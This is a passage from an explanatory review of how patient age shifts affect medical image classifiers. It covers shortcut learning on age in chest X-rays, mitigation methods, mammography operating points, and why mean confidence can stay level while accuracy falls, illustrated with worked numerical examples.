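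Networks that encoded age more strongly had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.81 for cardiomegaly and 0.82 for the "no finding" label. This supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it because, as the researchers point out, a network can encode age without using it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* extends the pattern to a chest X-ray foundation model, which under-diagnosed younger patients, among other groups, and showed larger disparities than board-certified radiologists did.

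### Can training remove the shortcut?

Yang and colleagues also tried several training methods that discourage shortcuts. One gives extra weight to the group with the worst results. Another trains a second model to predict the patient's group from the network's features, and trains the network to make that prediction fail. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, such methods closed the age gap in missed cardiomegaly with little loss of AUROC. But a small gap in one hospital's data did not guarantee a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the correlation between the gaps in the original and the new data was negative in five and weak in three. Fairness did carry over for others, including age and effusion, where the correlation was 0.98.

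For the "no finding" label, the models with the smallest gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have the largest gaps in expected calibration error (a correlation of −0.85). The table at the start shows why equal error rates conflict with calibration. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both age groups, yet a positive report is right 78% of the time in one and 31% in the other. A classifier that attaches the same confidence to both reports must be miscalibrated for at least one group. To be calibrated for both, it has to take age into account, which tends to make the error rates less equal.

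An older benchmark seems to contradict the finding that these methods work even within one dataset. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, retinal photographs and brain scans, and found no method that was significantly better than plain training. This may be partly because their main measure was AUROC within each group. A shortcut that raises every older patient's score by the same amount changes the error rates at a fixed threshold but not how those patients rank against each other, so removing it would do little for AUROC within that group.

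### Training on younger adults, testing on older ones

Unlike these two studies, *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, May 2026) deliberately varied the size of the age shift, for effusion in CheXpert and cardiomegaly in MIMIC-CXR. The researchers divided the patients into a training pool and a test pool, then drew X-rays from each with a probability that depended on age. A number γ set the strength of the shift, and at γ = 0 both sets kept the original age mix. At γ = 4 and γ = 8, according to the text, the training patients became younger and the test patients older.

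The printed formula gives the opposite result. With z for age on a scale from 0 to 1, and two fixed ages b₁ and b₂, the sampling weights are

training: e^(γ(z − b₁)), test: e^(−γ(z − b₂))

The training weight grows with age. At γ = 4, the oldest patient would be about 55 (e⁴) times as likely to enter the training set as the youngest, and at γ = 8 about 3,000 times. The fixed ages do not change these ratios, because each multiplies all the weights in its set by the same constant. The most likely explanation is a sign error, since the text also describes the test patients as having more disease and more complicated images than the training patients. But if the experiment followed the formula as printed, it tested a shift towards younger patients.

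To measure the age gap, Kurian and colleagues chose one operating point per model, using validation patients with the same age mix as the training set. They then fitted two logistic regressions of the chance of a positive report against age, one for diseased patients and one for healthy patients, and averaged the two slopes to get the change per decade. They describe this as a relative change in the true- and false-positive rates, but a logistic regression strictly gives the change in the odds. A value of 32% means that the odds of a positive report rise by about a third with each decade of age and triple over 40 years.

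The false-positive rate was the more age-dependent of the two. With plain training on MIMIC-CXR, the slope among healthy patients was about 0.035 per year. At that slope, a false-positive rate of 10% at age 40 would rise to about 31% at age 80.

The table gives the change per decade at γ = 0, 4 and 8, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

| Training method | Cardiomegaly, MIMIC-CXR | Effusion, CheXpert |
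|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 32%, 32%, 32% | 18%, 18%, 18% |
| Equal numbers from each age in every batch | 31%, 36%, 38% | 12%, 13%, 16% |
| Hiding age from an opponent | 22%, 31%, 32% | 12%, 13%, 18% |
| Extra weight on early mistakes | 24%, 28%, 30% | 12%, 13%, 13% |
| Extra weight on the worst age group | 21%, 29%, 36% | 12%, 15%, 16% |
| New decorrelation method | 18%, 21%, 23% | 8%, 7%, 9% |

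With plain training, the gap existed even without a shift, and a stronger shift barely changed it. But the shift made most existing remedies ineffective. On MIMIC-CXR, training the model to hide age from an adversary cut the gap by a third at γ = 0 but did not reduce it at γ = 8, while balancing the ages in each batch left the model worse than plain training. This may be because a training set skewed towards the young contains few older patients, so balancing repeats the same ones many times.

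The new method starts from an observation about training. After one pass through the data, the researchers calculated how far each score was from the truth, |p − y|, where y is 1 for disease and 0 for health. On average, this error fell steadily with age among diseased patients and rose steadily with age among healthy ones, as one would expect if the model had begun to use age as evidence. The method therefore fits a straight line to error against age in each small batch of training images, separately for the two groups, and penalises its slope β:

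loss = usual loss + λ · (C₁β₁² + C₀β₀²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and each C is larger when the batch covers a wide range of ages, so that slopes estimated from patients of similar age have little effect. Images far from the general trend also count for less. The penalty acts only on the straight-line trend, so the model can still use age in more complicated ways. Both weightings contribute little. The average gap on MIMIC-CXR was 20.8% with the full method, 21.3% without the reduced weight for unusual images and 22.8% without C.

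Averaged over the three shifts, the method reduced the gap by about 35% on MIMIC-CXR and 56% on CheXpert compared with plain training. It lowered AUROC by 0.3 and 0.15 points on a 100-point scale, whereas giving extra weight to early mistakes lowered it by about 3 points. All methods ranked patients less well as the shift grew. The new method's AUROC on MIMIC-CXR fell from 79 at γ = 0 to 76 at γ = 8.

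It is unclear how much of that fall comes from the mismatch in age, because the test patients changed along with the training patients, and older patients may be harder to diagnose whatever the training set. Kurian and colleagues did not include a model trained and tested on the older group, which would have answered this question. They also did not measure calibration. Given the trade-off Yang and colleagues found, a method that equalizes error rates across ages could well make confidence less reliable within each age group.

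### The operating point in breast screening

An age mismatch can do harm even if developers never retrain the model, because hospitals also use past patients to choose an operating point. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested this with three AI systems and screening data from Swedish women aged 40–74. They set each system's operating point, first with a representative group of women and then with women from a single age range, so that the system would find as many cancers as two radiologists reading the images together. They then applied each operating point to the whole screening population.

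| Women used to set the operating point | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40–49 | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Aged 50–69 | +6% to +7% | +26% to +37% |
| Aged 70–74 | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |

All three systems separated cancers from healthy breasts less well in women in their forties than in women over 70. Breast density is a likely cause, since younger women tend to have denser breasts and the systems did worst on the densest ones. Matching the radiologists in the younger group probably required a low threshold, and that same threshold flagged many healthy women of other ages.

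*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its model did best in women over 70 and progressively worse in younger groups, with the largest drop under 40. In EMBED, Kundu and colleagues also found that AUROC rose with age. But at their model's single operating point, sensitivity fell with age and was significantly lower in women aged 80 and over than in women under 50. A separate threshold for the oldest group raised its sensitivity by only 4.7%, leaving it well below average, so the shared threshold explained only part of the shortfall.

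Some systems show no such pattern. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British women and found no notable disadvantage for any age group compared with the first human reader. Its sensitivity compared particularly well with the reader's in women over 65. In a calibration check, the system somewhat overcalled women aged 50–59, mostly at thresholds outside the range the researchers used. But all the women were between 50 and 70, so the study doesn't cover women in their forties, where Schurz and colleagues found the most trouble, or women over 80. Comparing the system with a human reader could also hide an age effect that makes the images harder for both.

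*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) reports that the model performed robustly across demographic groups in 163,449 screening examinations with a three-dimensional form of mammography. The model did significantly worse on dense breasts, with an AUROC of 0.90. Age may therefore matter in mammography largely through breast density, and a hospital that checks only age could miss a change in density, the more important variable.

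### Skin and retinal images

Older patients are often easier to classify than younger ones in mammography, but they seem to be harder to classify in photographs of skin lesions. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built three training sets from the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin images. One had mostly younger patients, one had equal numbers in five age bands, and one had mostly older patients. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and equal numbers of men and women. They tested every model on the same evenly balanced group of patients.

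The AUROC was highest in patients aged 50 or under and lowest in those over 80, whatever the age mix of the training set. However, two of the three types of model did better on patients in their seventies after balanced training than after training mostly on younger patients, and training mostly on older patients slightly reduced performance in the youngest group. The researchers suggest that wrinkles, uneven pigment and visible blood vessels obscure the lesions on older skin. If so, collecting more images of older patients would help only up to a point.

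The evidence is tentative. Raumanns and colleagues ran each set-up with five random splits and chose not to test for significance. The training set with mostly older patients had about half as many images as the one with mostly younger patients (2,348 against 4,740), which could have worsened its results for older patients. On a separate set of Brazilian smartphone photographs, all the models did worse overall but again did best on the youngest patients.

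The size of an age effect depends heavily on the kind of image and on what researchers measure. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, the preprint of their chest X-ray study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also compared patients aged 18–40 with those aged 60–80 on skin and retinal images. The rate at which the classifier wrongly reported "no finding" on ISIC skin images differed by less than 2 percentage points, not a statistically significant difference. The rate of missed cases of retinopathy, a disease of the retina, differed by 43 points.

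Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues looked for such differences in the images themselves in *FedMedICL* (2024). Their 2023 workshop paper, *Unraveling the Effects of Age-Based Distribution Shifts on Medical Image Classifiers*, had already raised the question of age shift and stressed that uneven numbers of each diagnosis complicate any drop in performance. For *FedMedICL*, the researchers simulated hospitals whose mix of patients changed over time and compared ways of training a shared model. Balancing the diagnoses in each training batch worked best in five of six datasets. The exception was PAPILA, a collection of retinal photographs, where balancing the patient groups worked better.

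To explain the exception, they measured contrast, or how much brightness varies between neighbouring pixels, in patients under 60 and in those aged 60 or over. They expressed the difference as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. It was 0.01 for the chest X-rays in CheXpert, 0.14 for the skin images in HAM10000 and 0.40 for the retinal images in PAPILA. If contrast follows a bell curve, a d of 0.40 puts the average image from one age group at about the 66th percentile of the other. This fits the idea that age changes retinal images more than the others, although they confusingly write elsewhere that they grouped PAPILA's patients by skin type. Age can still leave traces in chest X-rays despite the low figure for CheXpert, since contrast is only one property of an image and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained could infer age from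 chest X-rays well.

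## Why can accuracy fall while mean confidence stays the same?

Accuracy can fall while mean confidence stays the same because a classifier computes its confidence from the image alone, whereas whether its prediction is right also depends on the patient's diagnosis. If the classifier is well calibrated, its mean confidence matches its accuracy for the patients on whom developers validated it, but the two may differ for patients of another age. In experiments on everyday photographs, confidence fell much less than accuracy when the photographs showed unfamiliar members of a familiar category. Few researchers have measured both confidence and accuracy by patient age, so much of what follows is inferred from other kinds of shift.

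### Two averages

For an image x, let c(x) be the classifier's confidence and Ŷ(x) the class it predicts. Let r(x) be the chance that this prediction is right:

r(x) = P(Y = Ŷ(x) | X = x)

Over any population of patients,

mean confidence = E[c(X)], accuracy = E[r(X)]

where E stands for the average over that population's images. Once training is over, c is a fixed function of the pixels. Two hospitals with identical images would get identical mean confidence, whatever illnesses their patients had. Their accuracy could still differ, because r involves the diagnosis Y, which the classifier never receives.

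The difference between the two averages, G = E[c(X)] − E[r(X)], is the classifier's average overconfidence. Between a source and a target population,

change in accuracy = change in mean confidence − change in G

So if mean confidence stays level, every point of lost accuracy becomes a point of added overconfidence.

In this invented example, a classifier reads the X-rays of 1,000 adults and 1,000 children. In each group, it gives 800 images a confidence of 0.95 and the other 200 a confidence of 0.70.

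| Confidence | Images in each group | Right in adults | Right in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 760 (95%) | 600 (75%) |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) |
| Mean 0.90 | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 720 (72%) |

Mean confidence is 0.90 in both groups, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. For the adults, accuracy is also 0.90, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. For the children, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18, which is also the drop in accuracy. A hospital that monitored only the scores would see identical scores for the two groups, although the classifier makes 100 mistakes in adults and 280 in children. It makes 200 of those 280 at a confidence of 0.95, which matters if the hospital uses confidence to decide which images a doctor must check.

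### How the gap opens

One possible reason the classifier is right less often in children is that the mix of patients at the same level of confidence is different. Suppose that a classifier gives a confidence of 0.90 to two kinds of X-ray. It is right for 95% of those that show the edge of the heart clearly and 75% of those in which a shadow overlaps the edge. If three quarters of the adult images at this level are clear, accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90%, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. If only a quarter of the children's images are clear, accuracy is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 75% = 80%, although the confidence is still 0.90.

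This is pure covariate shift, because P(Y | X) is the same in both populations. The score of 0.90 was too low for the clear images and too high for the others, and these errors cancelled only in the adult mix. Calibration on a validation set therefore depends partly on which patients are in it. Mammography may offer a real case. The three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested did worst on dense breasts, which are more common in younger women. If such a system gave dense and less dense breasts the same confidence, it would become less accurate in a younger population with no change in its scores. A developer could find this kind of problem in advance by checking calibration separately for dense breasts, or for each age group, in the validation data.

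That check fails for images unlike any in the source data, because the validation set contains none of them. A neural network reduces each image to a list of features, and its last layer turns a weighted sum of them into a score. Training shapes the features to separate the diagnoses in the training images, so they need not capture differences that were irrelevant to that task. A toddler's thymus could produce nearly the same features as an adult's enlarged heart, and so nearly the same score. Muringathuparambil and colleagues list several features of the body that change greatly between birth and adolescence, including lung size, the outline of the thymus and how far the bones have hardened. A classifier trained on adults could mistake any of these for disease.

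*Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) describes this failure in teledermatology, where doctors diagnose skin conditions from photographs sent to them. An unfamiliar but valid photograph can produce features that look ordinary, so scores designed to detect outliers miss it even though the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint of how this happens in chest X-rays. The researchers trained two networks on CheXpert, from Stanford, tested them on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and then used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a prediction. In 15 of the 18 cases where their DenseNet-121 correctly reported a pneumothorax with a score of at least 0.9, the highlighted region was the upper right lung. Grad-CAM highlighted the same region in all eight false alarms with scores that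 high. The researchers suggest that the network had learned where a pneumothorax usually is in the Stanford patients, some of whom had one because of a catheter inserted on the right side. A network that has learned such a pattern can give a high score to any image that fits it, whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax. The counts are small, and the two datasets differ in far more than age.

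A change in the diagnostic rule, or concept shift, is the most complete way to separate confidence from accuracy. Imagine a classifier that sees only the cardiothoracic ratio and has learned this formula for an enlarged heart from adults:

z = 0.4 × (ratio in % − 50)

A ratio of 50% gives a score of 0.50, 55% gives 0.88, and 58% gives 0.96. In adults a ratio of 58% is abnormal, so a prediction of "abnormal" at that ratio is usually right. In newborns the normal range extends to 60%, so the same prediction is usually wrong, but the confidence is still 0.96. Because the ratios and scores are the same in both groups, no statistic calculated from the images or the scores could show the difference in accuracy. A real classifier processes the whole X-ray and could in principle recognise a newborn, but training only on adults gives it no examples from which to learn a separate limit for newborns.

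### Errors that cancel

The classifier's confidence can also change considerably for individual patients without changing the mean. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children's X-rays are blurry because the child moved, and that the classifier's confidence for them is 0.20 lower than for typical adult images. If its confidence is 0.10 higher for another 400 images because they look more clear-cut than the adult ones, the two changes cancel. The change would be visible in the spread of the scores but not in their mean.

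A prevalence shift alone can produce a second kind of cancellation, between positive and negative predictions. The calibrated classifier in the earlier example scored 100 chest X-rays, 25 of them from patients with an enlarged heart, and its accuracy and mean confidence were both 0.87. The same classifier is now applied to 1,000 younger patients, only 5% of whom have an enlarged heart. We assume that sick and healthy patients each look the same as before.

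| Score (confidence) | Prediction | Images | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (0.90) | enlarged | 31 | 18 (59%) |
| 0.60 (0.60) | enlarged | 125 | 24 (19%) |
| 0.10 (0.90) | normal | 116 | 114 (98%) |
| 0.05 (0.95) | normal | 728 | 722 (99%) |

Mean confidence rises from 0.87 to 0.90 and accuracy rises from 0.87 to 0.88, so the two averages stay close even though the positive predictions have become much less accurate. The share of positive predictions that are right falls from 70% to 27%, while their mean confidence is 0.66. The classifier is now badly overconfident when it reports an enlarged heart and slightly underconfident when it does not. The two errors nearly cancel in the averages because there are far more negative predictions.

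The ECE of 0.08 reflects some of this, but overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out within each bin. The 147 predictions with a confidence of 0.90 appear perfectly calibrated because 132 of them (90%) are right, but the positive predictions among them are right 59% of the time and the negative ones 98%.

### When mean confidence does follow accuracy

The strictest condition is that c(x) = r(x) for every image in the target population, which makes the two averages equal whatever the mix of patients. A classifier would meet it if its confidence were exactly right for every possible image and the link between image and diagnosis stayed the same. This is close to the "strong" calibration that Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian.

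An age shift is fully visible in mean confidence if it only changes how many patients receive each level of confidence, and not how often the predictions at each level are right. Suppose that, in both adults and children, predictions at 0.95 are right 95% of the time and those at 0.70 are right 70% of the time. If the classifier gives each level of confidence to 500 children, mean confidence and accuracy both fall from 0.90 in adults to 0.825 in children.

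A miscalibrated classifier can still pass this test if its average overconfidence G is the same in both populations. For example, if a classifier is overconfident by five points in both adults and children, its mean confidence will differ between the two groups by the same amount as its accuracy, even though its mean confidence is five points too high in each group.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) compared a classifier's mean confidence before and after a wide range of natural and artificial shifts and found that the difference accurately predicted the change in performance. Mean confidence therefore does not always stay the same when accuracy falls, and a hospital might hope to use changes in confidence to estimate accuracy without diagnoses. Whether it can do so after a change in patients' ages depends on how that change affects G.

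### Distorted photographs

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's logits by one fitted number, could make a network well calibrated on new images from the same source. In the first large study of these questions, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues examined whether good calibration would survive a change in the images. Ideally, they wrote, a model would become less certain as it became less accurate, so that its calibration stayed the same.

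Researchers trained networks on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on copies with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and the ECE rose. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE when the shift was small, but the ECE increased significantly as the shift grew. In a simpler test, the researchers rotated images of handwritten digits or moved them sideways, and temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every other method except an unmodified network.

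The methods differed more in calibration than in accuracy. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, was the least accurate method on the original digits. But it had by far the best Brier score under strong shift, because it made far fewer confident errors. On photographs the best method was an *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Making one network larger did not help at medium or high levels of distortion.

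Ovadia and colleagues also tested the digit classifiers on images from a different dataset that contained no digits, so every answer was wrong. Most methods still gave high-confidence predictions. A child's X-ray is a less extreme test for a classifier trained on adults, because the right answer is usually among its options, but the result shows that unfamiliar images do not reliably produce low confidence scores.

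Blurred and rotated images look wrong to anyone. A child's X-ray, however, can be sharp, well exposed and correctly positioned, and differ from the training images only because the patient is a child. It is therefore more like a clear photograph of an unfamiliar kind of animal than a blurred photograph of a familiar one.

### Unseen members of a known category

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied this situation with everyday photographs. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some subtypes, then tested them on new photographs of those subtypes (seen) and of others (unseen). For example, a network might learn the category "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then have to classify a ship. "Vehicle" is still one of the labels it can choose, but its training included no ships.

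The experiments used five sets of photographs. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad categories, Living-17 covers living things, and Nonliving-26 covers man-made objects. In iNaturalist-25, the categories are biological orders and the subtypes are species. CIFAR-100, which has tiny images, served as a check. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, except on CIFAR-100, where the network was the smaller ResNet-18. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Each pair of figures gives the result for seen subtypes, then for unseen subtypes.

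| Photographs | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91% → 61% | 93% → 82% | 2.5 → 21.7 | 0.93 → 0.78 |
| Living-17 | 89% → 57% | 93% → 84% | 4.5 → 27.6 | 0.93 → 0.75 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84% → 45% | 88% → 72% | 4.4 → 26.5 | 0.92 → 0.76 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76% → 64% | 87% → 83% | 10.3 → 19.3 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85% → 45% | 91% → 79% | 6.2 → 33.8 | 0.89 → 0.73 |

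Confidence fell in every case, but by only about a quarter to two fifths as much as accuracy. Across the networks that Su and colleagues trained, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points and confidence by 2 to 16. Newer designs did no better. A vision transformer had the largest increase in ECE on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and ConvNeXt-T, another recent design, had the largest on Nonliving-26. The Brier score, which does not use bins, also worsened for every network, so the pattern does not depend on how the researchers binned predictions.

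The last column of the table shows a separate problem. For unseen subtypes, confidence was too high on average and also worse at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. Lowering all scores equally could correct the average but would leave their order unchanged. Su and colleagues also calculated the error rate when a system answers only its most confident cases, averaged over every possible cut-off. For unseen subtypes, this rate ranged from 2.3 times (iNaturalist-25) to 18 times (ImageNet-25) the rate for seen ones.

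#### The comparison with image corruption

Confidence might fall less than accuracy in the same way whenever a classifier gets worse. To test this, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five severity levels, to the photographs of seen subtypes. For each kind, they estimated the severity at which ResNet-50 would lose as much accuracy as it had lost on unseen subtypes, then compared the falls in confidence.

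| Photographs | Confidence lost on unseen subtypes | Confidence lost on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 10.8 points | 18.6 points |
| Living-17 | 8.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.2 points | 23.1 points |
| iNaturalist-25 | 3.8 points | 8.3 points |
| Average | 9.9 points | 17.3 points |

For the same loss of accuracy, corruption lowered confidence by nearly twice as much. Matching the losses makes the comparison fair, and averaging over many kinds of corruption means the result doesn't depend on any single kind. The iNaturalist figure is the least well supported, because only three kinds of corruption were mild enough to match its small loss of accuracy.

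Even a 17-point fall in mean confidence left the network more overconfident on corrupted images, because accuracy fell by about 28 points on average. An age shift that degraded the images would lower mean confidence more than one that changed only the anatomy, but confidence would still fall less than accuracy.

#### Why the unseen subtypes looked ordinary

Su and colleagues measured how far each photograph's features lay from the average features of the nearest training category. A randomly chosen photograph of an unseen subtype was further away than one of a seen subtype only 45% to 47% of the time, slightly less often than chance, so this distance did not mark unseen subtypes as novel. They attribute this to training only on broad categories, which pushes all the members of a category together, so that a new member ends up among the familiar ones. This is the mechanism suggested above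 for a child's thymus.

The variety of subtypes in training made a large difference to accuracy and calibration on unseen subtypes. The ImageNet-25 training data contain 117 kinds of dog, and accuracy on unseen dogs was 96%, with an ECE of 2.2 points. They contain only three kinds of big cat, and accuracy there fell from 96% to 5%. The ECE of 81 points implies that the network was still about 86% confident on average. Across the 25 categories, the number of seen subtypes correlated at −0.82 with overconfidence on unseen ones.

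Categories with many subtypes might be easier to classify, so the researchers also varied the number of subtypes while keeping the number of images per category the same. Going from one subtype to four reduced the rise in ECE from 31 to 23 points. If this carries over to patients, training on a thousand X-rays from people of many ages would limit the rise in ECE more than training on a thousand from adults in their fifties. None of the age studies described here tested this.

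Temperature scaling fitted on seen subtypes reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, but it remained far higher than on seen ones. Fitting the temperature on photographs of the unseen subtypes lowered their ECE to between 2 and 5 points. However, this requires correct labels for those photographs, and it made the network underconfident on the seen subtypes.

### From photographs to patients' ages

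All of these results come from everyday photographs, so extending them from unseen species to unseen age groups is an inference, though there is a good case for it. An adult-trained classifier that checks a child's X-ray for pneumonia is looking for a disease it was trained on, in a form it has not seen. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses the term *manifestation shift* for such unseen variants of a disease, and distinguishes it from corrupted images and from new scanners or protocols.

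A real age shift, however, involves both anatomy and image quality, because small children's X-rays are often hazier too. Based on Su and colleagues' evidence, the loss of image quality should lower confidence more than the change in anatomy does. How far mean confidence falls would then depend on the mix of the two, which probably differs between a specialist children's hospital and a general emergency department.

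Mean confidence also has less room to fall when a classifier has fewer classes. A network with 25 classes can spread its probability widely and have very low confidence, but a two-class medical classifier with a threshold of 0.5 can never have confidence below 0.5.

The most serious reservation is that Su and colleagues trained the networks in their main results from random starting values, whereas developers of medical classifiers often start with a network already trained on other images, as Inácio and colleagues did for all eight of their models. When Su's team repeated the ImageNet-25 test with a pretrained network, the rise in ECE shrank from 19 to 13 points. Confidence fell by 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes and by 0.56 points for each point lost to corruption, compared with 0.37 and 0.76 (or about 0.6, going by the main comparison) without pretraining.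 The difference between unseen subtypes and corrupted images therefore almost disappeared with pretraining, but the network was still overconfident.

It is unclear which version is closer to a classifier trained on adults and tested on children's X-rays. The pretrained network had learned from a broad range of photographs much like those in the test, which helped it detect that the unseen subtypes were different. Pretraining on everyday photographs may help an X-ray classifier less, since it teaches the network little about chests of any age. Pretraining on a large collection of X-rays might help more, but few of those collections include many infants. The safest reading of Su and colleagues is that confidence tends to fall less than accuracy, and that the gap varies with the network and its training.

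### What researchers have measured in medical images

Zhang and colleagues remark that confidence under shift has received less attention than performance. When they transferred their two networks from Stanford to Boston, the AUROC for pleural effusion fell from 0.93 to about 0.85 for both, yet the ECE in Boston was 0.181 for one and 0.100 for the other. For pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 had the largest fall in AUROC in the study, from 0.935 to 0.810, but an ECE of only 0.049. A loss of AUROC therefore does not reliably indicate the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE also has no sign, so these figures do not show whether the networks' confidence was too high or too low.

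Comparisons by age are scarcer still. Inácio and colleagues did not measure calibration in their adult-to-child benchmark, and its raw scores would also need careful interpretation. To keep rare diseases from having too little influence on training, they weighted diseased images by the ratio of healthy to diseased images. That weight multiplies the odds that the network learns. For a disease present in 5% of the training images, the weight is 19, and training pushes an image with a true 5% probability of disease towards a score of 0.50. The classifier's confidence would then be badly wrong even in adults. Such a weight has little effect on the ranking of patients, and therefore on the AUROC.

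The study closest to a direct comparison is *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023). It compared patients aged 60 or over with younger ones, using a network trained to distinguish eight types of skin lesion. It measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes, so high entropy roughly corresponds to low confidence. Accuracy differed considerably between the two age groups. When the most uncertain predictions were discarded, accuracy rose in both groups and the difference between them shrank. The network therefore tended to be less certain about its mistakes in the less accurate group.

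Here, confidence did respond to an age-related loss of accuracy, but the network had trained on many patients from both groups (8,260 images from the older and 10,892 from the younger). The result is therefore weak evidence about a classifier trained without one of the groups.

Mehta and colleagues trained another network on equal numbers of images from each age group to treat the groups more equally, but this made its uncertainty estimates less useful. The gap in overall accuracy narrowed, though partly because accuracy fell in both groups. When they discarded uncertain predictions this time, the gap widened, which means the remaining confident mistakes were concentrated more in one group.

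*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examined calibration across age, sex and skin tone for the three best melanoma classifiers from an international contest. It also tested them, without retraining, on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. The classifiers often overestimated the risk of melanoma and had calibration problems on new data. Overestimating the risk makes a classifier overconfident, in the sense used here, only for patients whose scores are above the threshold. If a patient below the threshold has a score of 0.20 and a true risk of 0.05, the classifier predicts "benign" with a confidence of 0.80, but such predictions are right 95% of the time, so its confidence is too low.

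Unequal group sizes also complicate direct comparisons between age groups, because the ECE tends to be too high in small groups. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared patients with light and dark skin and at first found that most calibration measures favoured those with light skin, but this difference was an artefact of the smaller number of patients with dark skin. Mean confidence and accuracy are plain averages, so a small sample makes them noisier but does not bias them. Reporting both for each age group, separately for positive and negative predictions, would avoid most of the ECE's sample-size bias and reveal the cancellation that an overall average hides.

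## Does a high confidence score still mean a prediction is right?

After a shift, a prediction with a high confidence score is usually still more likely to be right than one with a low score, but the difference can be small. Researchers have tested this mainly on images from new hospitals and on unfamiliar forms of a disease. They found many confident mistakes, and none of the other scoring methods they tried reliably caught them. Only a few studies compare age groups.

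### Scores that are too high and scores in the wrong order

Mean confidence describes a group, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. Scores for individual patients can be unreliable in two ways. All the scores may be too high, even though the predictions with the highest scores are still the most likely to be correct. Or wrong predictions may score about as high as correct ones.

The *failure-detection AUROC*, which Su and colleagues calculated for their photographs, measures how well confidence scores rank right predictions above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

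In the invented example of 1,000 adults and 1,000 children, 800 images in each group had a confidence of 0.95 and 200 had 0.70. The classifier was right about 900 adults and wrong about 100, which gives 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher score in 760 × 60 = 45,600 pairs, and the scores tie in another 38,800, which count as half. The failure-detection AUROC is therefore (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000 = 0.72. The same calculation for the children gives 0.56, close to guessing, although both groups have the same confidence scores.

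Rescaling can correct scores that are too high, but it cannot fix their order if correct predictions no longer tend to score higher than wrong ones. Suppose another classifier gives 500 patients a confidence of 0.98 and is correct for 95% of them, and gives 500 others 0.93 and is correct for 60%. A rule that accepts every prediction above 0.90 accepts all 1,000, including 225 errors. If developers rescale the scores to 0.95 and 0.60, the same rule accepts only the first 500, with 25 errors.

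For the 1,000 children, correct scores would be 0.75 and 0.60. Neither score would pass 0.90, so a radiologist would have to read every image. The new scores would be accurate on average but would not identify any predictions that are safe to accept. Temperature scaling has this limit in a two-class task with a threshold of 0.5 because it divides every logit by the same positive number, which leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged.

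Well-calibrated scores may not rank cases usefully either. The earlier model that gave everyone the group's average risk was well calibrated, but its scores could not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. For this reason, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* describes preventing silent failures as "orthogonal to calibration".

### Referring the doubtful cases

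A hospital might save radiologists' time by accepting predictions with confidence scores above 0.90 and sending the rest to a radiologist.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 800 | 800 |
| Errors among accepted cases | 40 (5%) | 200 (25%) |
| Referred to a radiologist | 200 | 200 |
| Errors among referred cases | 60 (30%) | 80 (40%) |
| Share of all errors referred | 60% | 29% |

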